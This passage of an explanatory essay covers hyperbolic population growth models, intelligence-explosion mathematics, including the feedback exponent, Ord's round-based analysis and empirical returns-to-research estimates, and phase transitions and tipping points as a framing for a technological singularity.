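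Later population estimates do not support the claim about Elizabeth I. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) repeated the calculation with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that growth up to 1700 follows a slower curve, which reaches infinity in 3130, and that only the data after 1700 give a date close to von Foerster's, 2030. An Elizabethan using Yakovenko's curve and today's estimates of earlier populations would have predicted a date about 1,100 years later than von Foerster's.

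### Why some growth has a finite date

In ordinary compound growth, the increase is proportional to size:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*, so *N* = *N*₀e^(*rt*)

where *N*₀ is the starting size and *r* the growth rate. The result becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date, and each doubling takes equally long.

Now suppose that the increase is proportional to the square of size, d*N*/d*t* = *cN*². The easiest way to solve this is to look at 1/*N*:

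d(1/*N*)/d*t* = −(1/*N*²)(d*N*/d*t*) = −*c*

So 1/*N* falls at a constant rate, and 1/*N* = 1/*N*₀ − *ct*. It reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*cN*₀), where *N* becomes infinite.

Two populations both start out growing at 2% a year. One has compound growth, and after 50 years it is 2.7 times its starting size. In the other, *cN*₀ is 0.02, so the population reaches infinity after exactly 50 years. It first doubles after 25 years, then after another 12.5, then after another 6.25. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so infinitely many fit within the 50 years.

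Johansen and Sornette point out that any power of *N* greater than 1, not only the square, produces a finite date, and the 1960 fit corresponds to a power of 2.01. Sandberg notes that many economists choose equations for the growth of knowledge that exclude this outcome, because infinite knowledge is implausible. He finds that precaution unnecessary, because a model can describe growth well for centuries even if it would give absurd results later, provided that nobody applies it to that later period.

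The derivation also gives a test for hyperbolic growth. If we plot 1/*N* against time, hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line falling to zero. Yakovenko's plot is nearly straight from 1800 to 2000. After 2000, the points curve above the line.

### More people, more ideas, more people

The 1960 paper offered cooperation as the reason for accelerating growth but did not explain in detail how it worked. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two assumptions. The first is that more people have more ideas, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. If *A* is the level of technology, *L* the population and *B* a constant, technology improves at the rate

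(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *BL*

The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, who thought that population grows until it has used up any gain in income. Better technology then leads to more people instead of richer people. In Kremer's model, this makes the growth rate of population a fixed multiple *m* of the growth rate of technology:

(d*L*/d*t*)/*L* = *mBL*, so d*L*/d*t* = *mBL*²

This is growth proportional to the square of size. The multiple *m* depends on how quickly extra workers become less productive when technology stays the same.

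Kremer's model predicts that the growth rate of population rises in proportion to population. Estimates collected by the economist DeLong (1998) imply population growth of 0.04% a year between the years 1 and 1000, 0.2% between 1500 and 1750, and 1.8% between 1950 and 1998. From the first of these periods to the last, the average population rose nearly twentyfold and the growth rate about fortyfold. The two rose only roughly in proportion, but under compound growth the rate would have stayed constant.

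Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, such as those of Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. This supports the mechanism more directly than a fitted curve does. But the comparison involves only a few regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

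The second assumption stopped holding when richer people began to have fewer children. World fertility has fallen from 5.3 children per woman in 1963 to about 2.2 (James, *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children*, 2026). That is close to the family size von Foerster and his colleagues wanted their peoplo-stat to bring about, but it came mostly from parents' own decisions. Replacement fertility, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run, is about 2.1. The United Nations expects the world to fall below it around 2050, but according to an analysis reported in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), it probably already has.

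In Kremer's equations, if the population *L* is constant, *BL* is constant too. Technology then grows at a steady compound rate instead of reaching infinity at a finite date, because new ideas no longer increase the number of people who can have further ideas.

The fall in fertility rules out one route to explosive growth, but other feedback loops could still produce it. Johansen and Sornette show that even with a fixed population, technology and capital can reach infinity together if both contribute strongly enough to research. Sandberg adds that copyable minds, such as AI systems, would make extremely rapid growth likely.

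### Regime change, growth modes and random shocks

Johansen and Sornette thought the infinity marked a real event. When they fitted a simple power law to world population, it reached infinity in 2078. Adding oscillations that speed up as the date approaches moved their best estimate to 2056. They repeated the fit on eight versions of the data with points added or left out, and seven gave dates within ten years of 2052. A similar fit to the Dow Jones share index since 1790 gave 2053.

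They took a mathematical singularity to represent an abrupt change of regime, smoothed out by friction and the finite size of the system, and did not expect populations or share prices to become infinite. Their example is a coin spinning on a table, which rattles faster and faster until friction suddenly stops it. They interpreted the slowdown in population growth after 1970 as a sign that the transition had started. They claimed that the present era would end irreversibly and that no new invention could prevent this, because inventions add to the acceleration. Their scenarios for what might follow included a severe recession on a dying planet, a society that values knowledge above material wealth, and the colonisation of other planets.

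This interpretation is hard to test because Johansen and Sornette counted the slowdown, 80 years before the predicted date, as support, and continued acceleration would have supported it too. The population equation has seven adjustable constants and relatively few data points, so the agreement between the dates is less impressive than it looks. The share index is a better test. Their fit implied that the Dow Jones would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, but it ended 2020 below 31,000. They had warned readers to be very cautious about such extrapolations.

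In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson instead described the history of the world economy as three periods of compound growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. In one of his fits, the economy doubled about every 224,000 years during hunting, every 900 years during farming and every 6 years during industry. The curve bends upwards like a hyperbola because growth in each period is more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before, but compound growth never reaches infinity, so there is no singular date.

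Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that the economy would enter another mode within the following century, doubling in days or weeks. If the next step resembled the last one, a doubling time of six years would shrink to about two weeks. This forecast is based on only two transitions, which are very little evidence for a regularity. It also leaves open what the new mode would consist of, although Hanson considered machine intelligence a candidate.

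In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman added random shocks to a model in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, so output reaches infinity at a different date in each simulated history. When he fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the median date was 2047. Roodman did not believe that output could become infinite. He took the result as a reason to doubt that the steady growth of recent decades is stable, and he considered both collapse and explosion possible.

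Roodman's approach improves on a single date by giving a range of outcomes with probabilities. But those probabilities allow only for the kinds of shocks in the model. They don't include the chance that the relationship between size and growth has changed, as it did for population. Roodman acknowledged that growth in recent decades was slower than one would expect from the model.

It is hard to tell from the historical record which of these accounts is right. According to Johansen and Sornette, Hanson plotted his own data on world output against the time left until 2050 and got a reasonably straight line, as hyperbolic growth would require, with wiggles at the transitions. Yakovenko found that population growth switched to a faster curve around 1700, which fits Hanson's idea of separate modes, although both curves are hyperbolic. The accounts differ more clearly about growth between transitions.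 In Hanson's model, the growth rate settles at a constant value once a new mode has taken over, whereas in Roodman's it should tend to keep rising as the economy grows.

### What happens before the date

A curve that runs to infinity must stop describing a real population before it gets there. Under the 1960 formula, the population would have been about 120 billion in May 2025 and would have doubled in the next nine months, the length of a pregnancy. About eleven hours before the singularity, there would be one person for every square metre of land. Von Foerster and his colleagues recognised that the formula also fails for the distant past. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, and they explained that its assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back.

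*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola from a more general growth equation by assuming that a feedback term is small. That term becomes large near the singular date, so the approximation fails before the population becomes infinite.

The hyperbola gives no information about what comes next. Suppose that *C* is a constant, *t*ₛ the singular date and *w* a number of years that sets how early the curve starts to bend. Two researchers have proposed ways to continue the curve *C*/(*t*ₛ − *t*) without an infinity:

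- Yakovenko replaces it with *N* = *C*/√((*t*ₛ − *t*)² + *w*²), which rises to a peak at *t*ₛ and then falls.
- The physicist Sergei Kapitza, whose proposal Yakovenko discusses, used *N* = (*C*/*w*) arccot((*t*ₛ − *t*)/*w*), which keeps rising and levels off.

Long before *t*ₛ, both curves are almost identical to the original hyperbola, so data from that period could not show whether the population would shrink or settle at a high level. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's version because it does not fit the recent slowdown, so he relies on data from after growth had departed from the hyperbola. His own continuation predicts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations figure that DeGeurin cites, 8.3 billion in 2026, is already above that peak, though Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower.

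The model must therefore fail by the singular date at the latest. That date depends on the equation and the data it is fitted to, and different fits for the same population have given 2026, 2030, 2052 and 2078. Nobody can observe the crossing, because the number of people can never be infinite.

The model's failure can be observed, so it can also serve as a threshold. We could say that the 1960 formula has failed once its estimate has exceeded the real population by more than 21%, three times its original typical error, for five consecutive years. The error passed 21% around 2003 and kept growing, so the formula had failed by about 2008, 18 years before doomsday. Someone could have adopted this definition in 1960 without knowing whether the formula would fail, or that smaller families would be the cause.

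## A threshold in the strength of self-improvement

The loop between population and ideas weakened when richer parents began to have fewer children. AI that does research could create a similar loop, and copying a program takes much less time than raising a researcher. The supposed threshold is a particular strength of that loop. Progress keeps speeding up above it and slows below it unless outside effort keeps growing.

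### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). We can set out his argument in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
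4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The definition does not imply that anyone will build such a machine. Good's failed forecast of its arrival was a separate claim, so it does not affect the argument.

Surpassing every individual does not guarantee that a machine can design better machines, because companies with thousands of employees design today's AI systems, and the machine could still be a worse designer than a company. The inference works if the machine also surpasses whole teams. If people have already built the best machine they can, a better designer can improve on it, provided that a better machine is possible.

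An explosion also requires that the process can repeat, an assumption that Good left implicit, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Even endless repetition is not enough. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale and its successors add 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 120. Good's argument therefore needs another premise about how large the gains are and how quickly they come.

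### The exponent *r*

The standard model supplies that premise with a single number. If *A* is the capability of AI and *k* a positive constant, progress follows

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

The exponent *r* tells us how strongly capability feeds back into progress. When *A* doubles, progress per year becomes 2^*r* times as large, and the growth rate, which is progress relative to *A*, becomes 2^(*r*−1) times as large. So the growth rate falls as *A* rises if *r* is below 1, stays constant if *r* equals 1, and rises if *r* is above 1. In the last case *A* reaches infinity after

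*t** = 1/((*r* − 1)*g*)

years, where *g* is the growth rate at the start. The table shows what happens if *A* starts at 1 and initially grows at 50% a year.

| *r* | *A* after 2 years | *A* after 10 years | *A* becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 6 | never |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 12 | never |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | after 20 years |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | no value | after 4 years |

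Defining the threshold as *r* = 1 does not require predicting a date, because the date also depends on *g*. With *r* = 1.1, growth reaches infinity in 20 years if it starts at 50% a year and in 200 years if it starts at 5%. The definition also doesn't imply that *r* is above 1 or ever will be. But it is hard to tell from observed growth whether *r* has passed the threshold. After two years, the curves for *r* = 1 and *r* = 1.1 still differ by less than 6%.

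*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) shows what further assumptions are needed to predict a date. The model uses processor performance to represent machine intelligence, and assumes that it doubles every 18 months and that humans start out 100 times as intelligent as machines. Machines catch up after ten years and take over their own design, which raises *r* from 1 to 2. Their intelligence becomes infinite about two years later. Kendiukhov offered these numbers only as an illustration. If humans start out 1,000 times as intelligent, the date moves five years later, but if *r* stays at 1, the model gives no date.

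### What *r* consists of

Researchers usually derive *r* from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant. *λ* accounts for duplicated effort. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, but if *λ* is 0.7, it multiplies progress by only 1.6. *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 1.4.

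With a constant number of human researchers, the exponent is 1 − *β*, which is below 1. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that *A* measures its efficiency. A fixed stock *C* of computing power can then run *L* = *CA* AI researchers, so doubling the efficiency doubles the workforce. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

The exponent is now *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, which exceeds 1 when *λ* is greater than *β*. Kremer's population model has the same mechanism, with people in place of copies of a program. If *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5, the exponent is 0.5 with human researchers and 1.2 with AI researchers. Automation can therefore move research past the threshold even if ideas get harder to find as quickly as before.

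Ord points out that this is a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not smarter. He regards the model as a lower bound, since AI could also work on its own intelligence. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the model treats the number of researchers as a substitute for their ability. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

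### Faster than exponential but never infinite

When progress is a power of *A*, all growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. Suppose progress is *f*(*A*), where *f* can be any positive function. A small gain d*A* then takes a time d*A*/*f*(*A*), and the whole climb from the starting value *A*₀ takes

*t** = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to infinity

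If this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition, *A* becomes infinite at a finite date. For example, if *f*(*A*) = *A*² and *A* starts at 1, *A* becomes infinite after one unit of time. But if *f*(*A*) = *A*, every doubling takes equally long, so *A* keeps growing without ever becoming infinite.

The function *A* log *A* lies between the two. The growth rate is log *A*, which rises without limit, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential curve. But the integral is infinite, so the solution, *A* = *A*₀^(e^*t*), is finite at every date. If *A* starts at 10, it is about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and more than 10²⁰ after three.

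Research might follow this curve if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of *A*. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred this form because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. But it is a narrow case, because a little duplicated effort would make growth slower than exponential.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, while in Type II output becomes infinite at a finite date. Type I can arise if machines do all the work of producing goods while technology keeps improving at a steady rate, and Type II can arise if machines also produce the new ideas.

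So a record of rising growth rates does not show that a singular date lies ahead. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If that pattern continued forever, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, and would never become infinite.

### Feedback in rounds

These equations assume that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, a laboratory has to design and train a model before that model can work on its successor. Ord therefore also describes self-improvement as a series of rounds:

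*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ)

If every round takes the same amount of time, *A* cannot become infinite at a finite date, however fast *f* grows, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. For example, *f*(*A*) = *A*² gives a singularity in the continuous model, but with rounds of equal length *A* grows only as a double exponential.

Rounds can get shorter, however. Ord calls the length of round *n* its generation time, *T*ₙ, and proves that *A* becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

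- The sum of all the generation times is finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. He names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a finite journey into infinitely many steps.
- The sum of all the gains is infinite, so that *A* passes every finite level.

Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. If round *n* takes 1/*n* years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. If round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 years, and *A* becomes infinite in that time even if round *n* adds only 1/*n* to it.

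The theorem implies that someone looking for a singularity should measure how long each round of self-improvement takes. Capability can double in less and less time simply because each round brings a bigger gain, but a singularity also needs the time per round to shrink towards zero. Ord thinks it very unlikely that it can. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, and finding a better way to train models might take months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the model does not change.

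This result is about whether progress becomes infinite, but progress could become dangerously fast while remaining finite. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's worth of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

### Solomonoff's example

Ord uses a model from 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, to show how shrinking rounds can produce a singularity. Suppose that computers do the research needed to double their own speed. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

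2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, for example because engineers need that long to build and test new machines.

| Years since the start | Speed with no minimum round | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | no value | 512 |
| 10 | no value | 537 million |

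The minimum round length changes the exponent *r*. While the rounds are getting shorter, the growth rate is proportional to speed, so *r* is 2. Once every round takes three months, speed doubles at regular intervals, so *r* is 1. The two versions are identical for the first 3.75 years. Whether speed then becomes infinite within three months or stays finite depends on how short a round can get, which nobody could tell from the speeds up to that point.

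Three months is a realistic figure for AI, since large training runs can take that long or longer, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Laboratories can also improve a model after its main training, and more efficient training could shorten the runs, but Chan and colleagues don't know how far either can go. Ord expects growth during an explosion to accelerate while rounds get shorter, settle at a fast exponential rate when they can shrink no further, and level off as AI approaches some upper limit.

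### Estimates of the returns to research

Most empirical work estimates the ratio *λ*/*β*, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles once. Many researchers also call this ratio *r*, but it is clearer to call it the returns ratio. It exceeds 1 exactly when the exponent *r* does, although the two numbers usually differ. If *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5, the exponent is 1.2 and the returns ratio is 1.4.

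In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the ratio for three fields, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson and Eth (2025) argued that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli compares these results with a new estimate and earlier ones by Davidson and Houlden (2025) and by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024).

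| Field | Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | above 1 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Several fields | Davidson and Eth | none | 1–4 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
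| Cost of running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above 1. The data are therefore compatible with a self-improvement loop that keeps accelerating or one that slows until it stops.

Chan and colleagues worked out what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would mean if AI did all AI research and nothing else held it back. The estimates average 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, and the model reaches infinity about two months later.

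The value of *λ* in this calculation is suspicious because it means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress. Jones's model assumes that duplicated effort keeps *λ* at or below 1. If *λ* were 1 and *β* stayed the same, *r* would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate.

The data have other weaknesses. Counts of papers in one field leave out ideas borrowed from other fields. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the apparent progress in software may be due to more or better chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

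A shortage of computing power could matter more than any of this, because researchers need it to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the threshold depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. If it can do so easily, an explosion requires only that *λ* exceed *β*. If it can't, extra AI researchers soon have to wait for computing power, and an explosion requires *β* to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. But if *β* were negative, a constant number of human researchers could also have caused an explosion. Ho and Whitfill also considered an intermediate case in which computing power accounts for two thirds of the research input. This divides the returns ratio by three and puts all their central estimates below 1.

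Tadepalli replaces the single threshold with two, one for efficiency and one for capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Both must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require humans slow the research down. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

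Tadepalli estimates the returns ratio for efficiency by dividing its growth rate by that of research staff, which gives 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. The corresponding ratio for capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the chosen ranges and the model ignores the computing power needed for training and experiments. The outcome depended most on the rate of efficiency progress. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

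Chan and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but were probably approaching it. Company figures on how much research AI leads cannot by themselves show whether the threshold has been reached, because they measure AI's share of the work rather than a rate of return.

### Thorstad's objections

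The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have not provided the evidence it needs. This is a fair criticism of anyone who predicts the explosion, given how many estimates straddle 1, but it does not apply to someone who only defines the threshold.

Thorstad also argued that good ideas become harder to find. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But the standard model already includes this effect as *β*. The dispute is over whether a workforce of AI systems doing research would grow fast enough to outweigh it, which cannot be determined from the history of a human workforce.

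His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If one stage of research is hard to speed up, speeding up the others helps less and less. Tadepalli's model partly addresses this, because an explosion can occur in it even though AI never takes over every task, as long as the human share shrinks quickly enough. But this only covers tasks that AI can learn to do, not a shortage of chips or experiments that take a fixed time.

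Physical limits also rule out endless growth, but a hyperbola could still fit much of the rise before it fails, as with population. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reject infinite output as physically impossible but think that full automation could raise economic growth towards 20–30% a year, the historical rate at which computing power has accumulated. Even growth that fast corresponds to *r* = 1 if its rate settles at a constant.

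Thorstad observed that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in fields such as chess. If intelligence responds so weakly to better inputs, self-improvement may be too weak to become a runaway process. This objection depends on how we measure improvement.

### Capability has no agreed unit

In chess, an advantage of 400 Elo points means ten-to-one odds in favour of the stronger player. Suppose a program gains 100 points every year. Its Elo rating rises at a constant rate, so *r* is 0 on that scale. But its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by 1.8 every year, which is exponential improvement, so *r* is 1 if we measure progress by the odds. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of the strength that determines the odds, and he doubts that either scale is the right one. The linear progress in chess is therefore weak evidence that the feedback loop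 is weak.

A singular date depends less on the choice of scale than *r* does. If *A* becomes infinite on some date, so does log *A*, even though it grows much more slowly until then. But growth that is faster than exponential on one scale may be only exponential on the other. For example, when *A* grows at the rate *A* log *A*, log *A* grows exponentially.

Whether a quantity becomes infinite can depend on the scale used to measure it. If a system's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and then to zero, the average number of tasks per error rises from 10 to 100 and then becomes infinite, while accuracy rises from 90% to 99% and then stops at 100%. Ord compares this to the time horizon published by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in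 METR's test, but the system might still lack creativity or learn slowly. Kendiukhov had argued that if machine intelligence becomes infinite, every other kind of singularity must have happened too, but this holds only if the quantity that becomes infinite covers all the abilities in question.

### Testing the exponent on observed growth

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose a direct test. For a capability score *I*, they plot the logarithm of its rate of improvement against the logarithm of *I*. If d*I*/d*t* = *kI*^*r*, the points lie on a straight line with slope *r*. They estimate the slope over a moving window of time and test whether it exceeds 1 by more than chance would explain. If it does, and neither electrical power nor data bandwidth is limiting progress, they count this as evidence for a runaway loop.

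The test can fail, which is a merit, but Jafari and colleagues wrongly claim that the slope does not depend on how the score is scaled. Suppose a score grows exponentially, so that the slope is 1. If we add 10 points to every score, the rate of improvement stays the same, but the slope becomes 2 when the original score is 10. Their own scale also sets capability to 0 on a reference date, and 0 has no logarithm.

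A steep slope also does not show that AI is improving itself. If a company hires researchers and buys chips faster and faster, the slope could exceed 1 even if AI contributed nothing. Noise also makes the slope hard to measure precisely. If the noise in the rate of improvement is as large as the spread in capability, both on a logarithmic scale, their formula implies that reliably distinguishing a slope of 1.1 from a slope of 1 would take about 600 independent measurements. More fundamentally, Ord adds that whether a loop reaches infinity depends on its behaviour at every level of capability, so no finite set of measurements can confirm or rule it out without an assumption about the rest of the curve.

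A controlled experiment could answer a more modest question. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many innovations they produce. A laboratory could also keep its computing power and human staff constant on one project and let each AI system help build the next. The threshold would count as crossed if the growth rate, measured on a scale fixed in advance, rose in each of four successive generations. A company that keeps buying chips for its main models could run such a project separately, although the result might not hold for larger models.

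## What makes a change a phase transition

An AI research loop with *r* just above 1 works in the same way as one with *r* just below it, except that its growth keeps speeding up. People who call the singularity a phase transition have a bigger difference in mind, a change in the form of organisation, as when water freezes. They borrow the term from physics, where a phase transition requires three things:

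- a control parameter, which is the condition that someone varies from outside, such as temperature
- an order parameter, which is a measured quantity that tells one phase from another
- a value of the control parameter at which the order parameter jumps or starts to change non-smoothly.

According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), researchers have applied this vocabulary to neural networks, with training time or model size in place of temperature and accuracy in place of magnetisation. These substitutions are harmless as long as the new quantities meet all three requirements.

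### Water and magnets

In a kettle at normal pressure, temperature is the control parameter and density can serve as the order parameter. At 100 °C the density drops from about 960 kg per cubic metre to 0.6, and none of the water settles at a density in between. The water gradually turns to steam, and the temperature stays at 100 °C until it has all boiled. Physicists call this an abrupt, or first-order, transition.

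Iron, by contrast, becomes magnetised without a jump as it cools. Each atom acts as a tiny magnet, and neighbouring atoms tend to line up, but heat jumbles them. Above about 770 °C their directions cancel out, so the iron has no magnetisation of its own. Below that temperature, the magnetisation grows smoothly from zero. The boundary is still sharp, because the magnetisation is zero above it and rises steeply just below it. This is called a continuous, or second-order, transition.

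Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, point out that "critical" has two meanings. In physics, a critical point marks a continuous transition, while in ecology and climate science, a critical transition is an abrupt jump. They also note that a first-order transition can be fully reversible. Boiling is abrupt, for example, but steam condenses when it cools. Comparing the singularity to a phase transition therefore doesn't imply that it will be sudden or irreversible.

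### A threshold in one equation

The simplest model of a continuous transition is an energy function:

*E*(*m*) = *am*²/2 + *m*⁴/4

Here *a* is the control parameter and *m* the order parameter. In a magnet, *a* would measure how far the temperature is above the critical value, and *m* would be the magnetisation. The system settles where the energy is lowest, like a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. To find the valleys, we look for places where the slope is zero:

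d*E*/d*m* = *am* + *m*³ = *m*(*a* + *m*²) = 0

One solution is always *m* = 0. If *a* is negative, there are two more, *m* = +√(−*a*) and *m* = −√(−*a*). The curvature, d²*E*/d*m*² = *a* + 3*m*², shows which of these are valleys. At *m* = 0 it equals *a*, and at the other two it equals −2*a*. So when *a* is positive, the only valley is at *m* = 0. When *a* is negative, *m* = 0 is the top of a hill with a valley on either side. At *a* = −0.25, for example, the valleys lie at +0.5 and −0.5.

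The order parameter *m* does not change smoothly at *a* = 0. When *a* falls from 0 to −0.01, *m* changes by 0.1, but when *a* falls from −0.25 to −0.26, *m* changes by only about 0.01.

The threshold *a* = 0 is exact, but we cannot predict from it whether *a* will ever reach zero. If *a* starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 a year, it reaches zero after ten years, but if it levels off at 0.2, it never does. We also cannot predict from the threshold which state will follow. The two valleys are equally deep, so the slightest push at the top of the hill determines which one the system enters, as with Maxwell's rock on the ridge. The example shows that we can define a threshold without predicting an outcome.

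The function does make a conditional prediction. If *a* falls to −0.25, *m* will end up at either +0.5 or −0.5. Without such a prediction, nobody could test whether the function describes a real magnet.

The exactness also depends on a perfect balance between positive and negative values of *m*. Suppose a weak outside field *h* favours positive values, which adds −*hm* to the energy. Even if *h* is only 0.001, *m* is 0.1 at *a* = 0 and about 0.01 at *a* = 0.1. The magnetisation now rises smoothly as *a* falls, and there is no exact value of *a* at which it begins. Societies rarely face two equally favoured outcomes, so this kind of threshold would often blur for them too.

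### Bistability, hysteresis and tipping points

At *a* = −0.25 and *h* = 0, the system is bistable, meaning that it has two stable states under the same conditions. Suppose it starts at *m* = +0.5 and we slowly make *h* negative, so that the field favours negative *m*. The valley around the system gets shallower. At *h* = −0.048, when *m* has fallen to 0.29, the valley disappears and the system moves to *m* = −0.58. Returning *h* to zero does not bring it back, because it remains in the valley on the negative side, now at *m* = −0.5. To bring it back, we would have to raise *h* to +0.048. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and Krueger and colleagues note that magnets store information in this way.

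A tipping point is the value of a control parameter at which a stable state disappears and the system moves to another. Here the tipping points are −0.048 when *h* is decreasing and +0.048 when it is increasing. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) uses nearly the same definition but also includes cases in which the state persists but loses its stability.

Bose and Ghosh (2019), in *Bifurcation and Criticality*, give an example from biology, a population that dies out if it becomes too sparse. Its density *x* follows

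d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*) − *bx*/(*c* + *x*)

where *b* sets the strength of a loss that hits sparse populations hardest, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 0.2. When *b* is 0.35, a population above 0.3 recovers to 0.5, and one below 0.3 dies out. When *b* passes 0.36, the stable density, which has by then sunk to 0.4, disappears, and every population dies out. A few survivors could multiply again only if *b* fell below 0.2. But if *c* is 1, the population shrinks continuously to zero as *b* rises to 1, with no collapse. The same equation can therefore produce a jump or a gradual decline.

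Krueger and colleagues describe three ways a system can tip. A condition can drift slowly past a tipping point, a random disturbance can knock the system out of its stable state before the condition reaches that point, or a condition can change too fast for the system to keep up. Only the first gives a fixed boundary for the condition itself. Perhaps a society could adjust to a certain level of automation over fifty years but not over five. The definition would then have to set the boundary by the speed of automation, because the level is the same in both cases.

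### Why the number of parts matters

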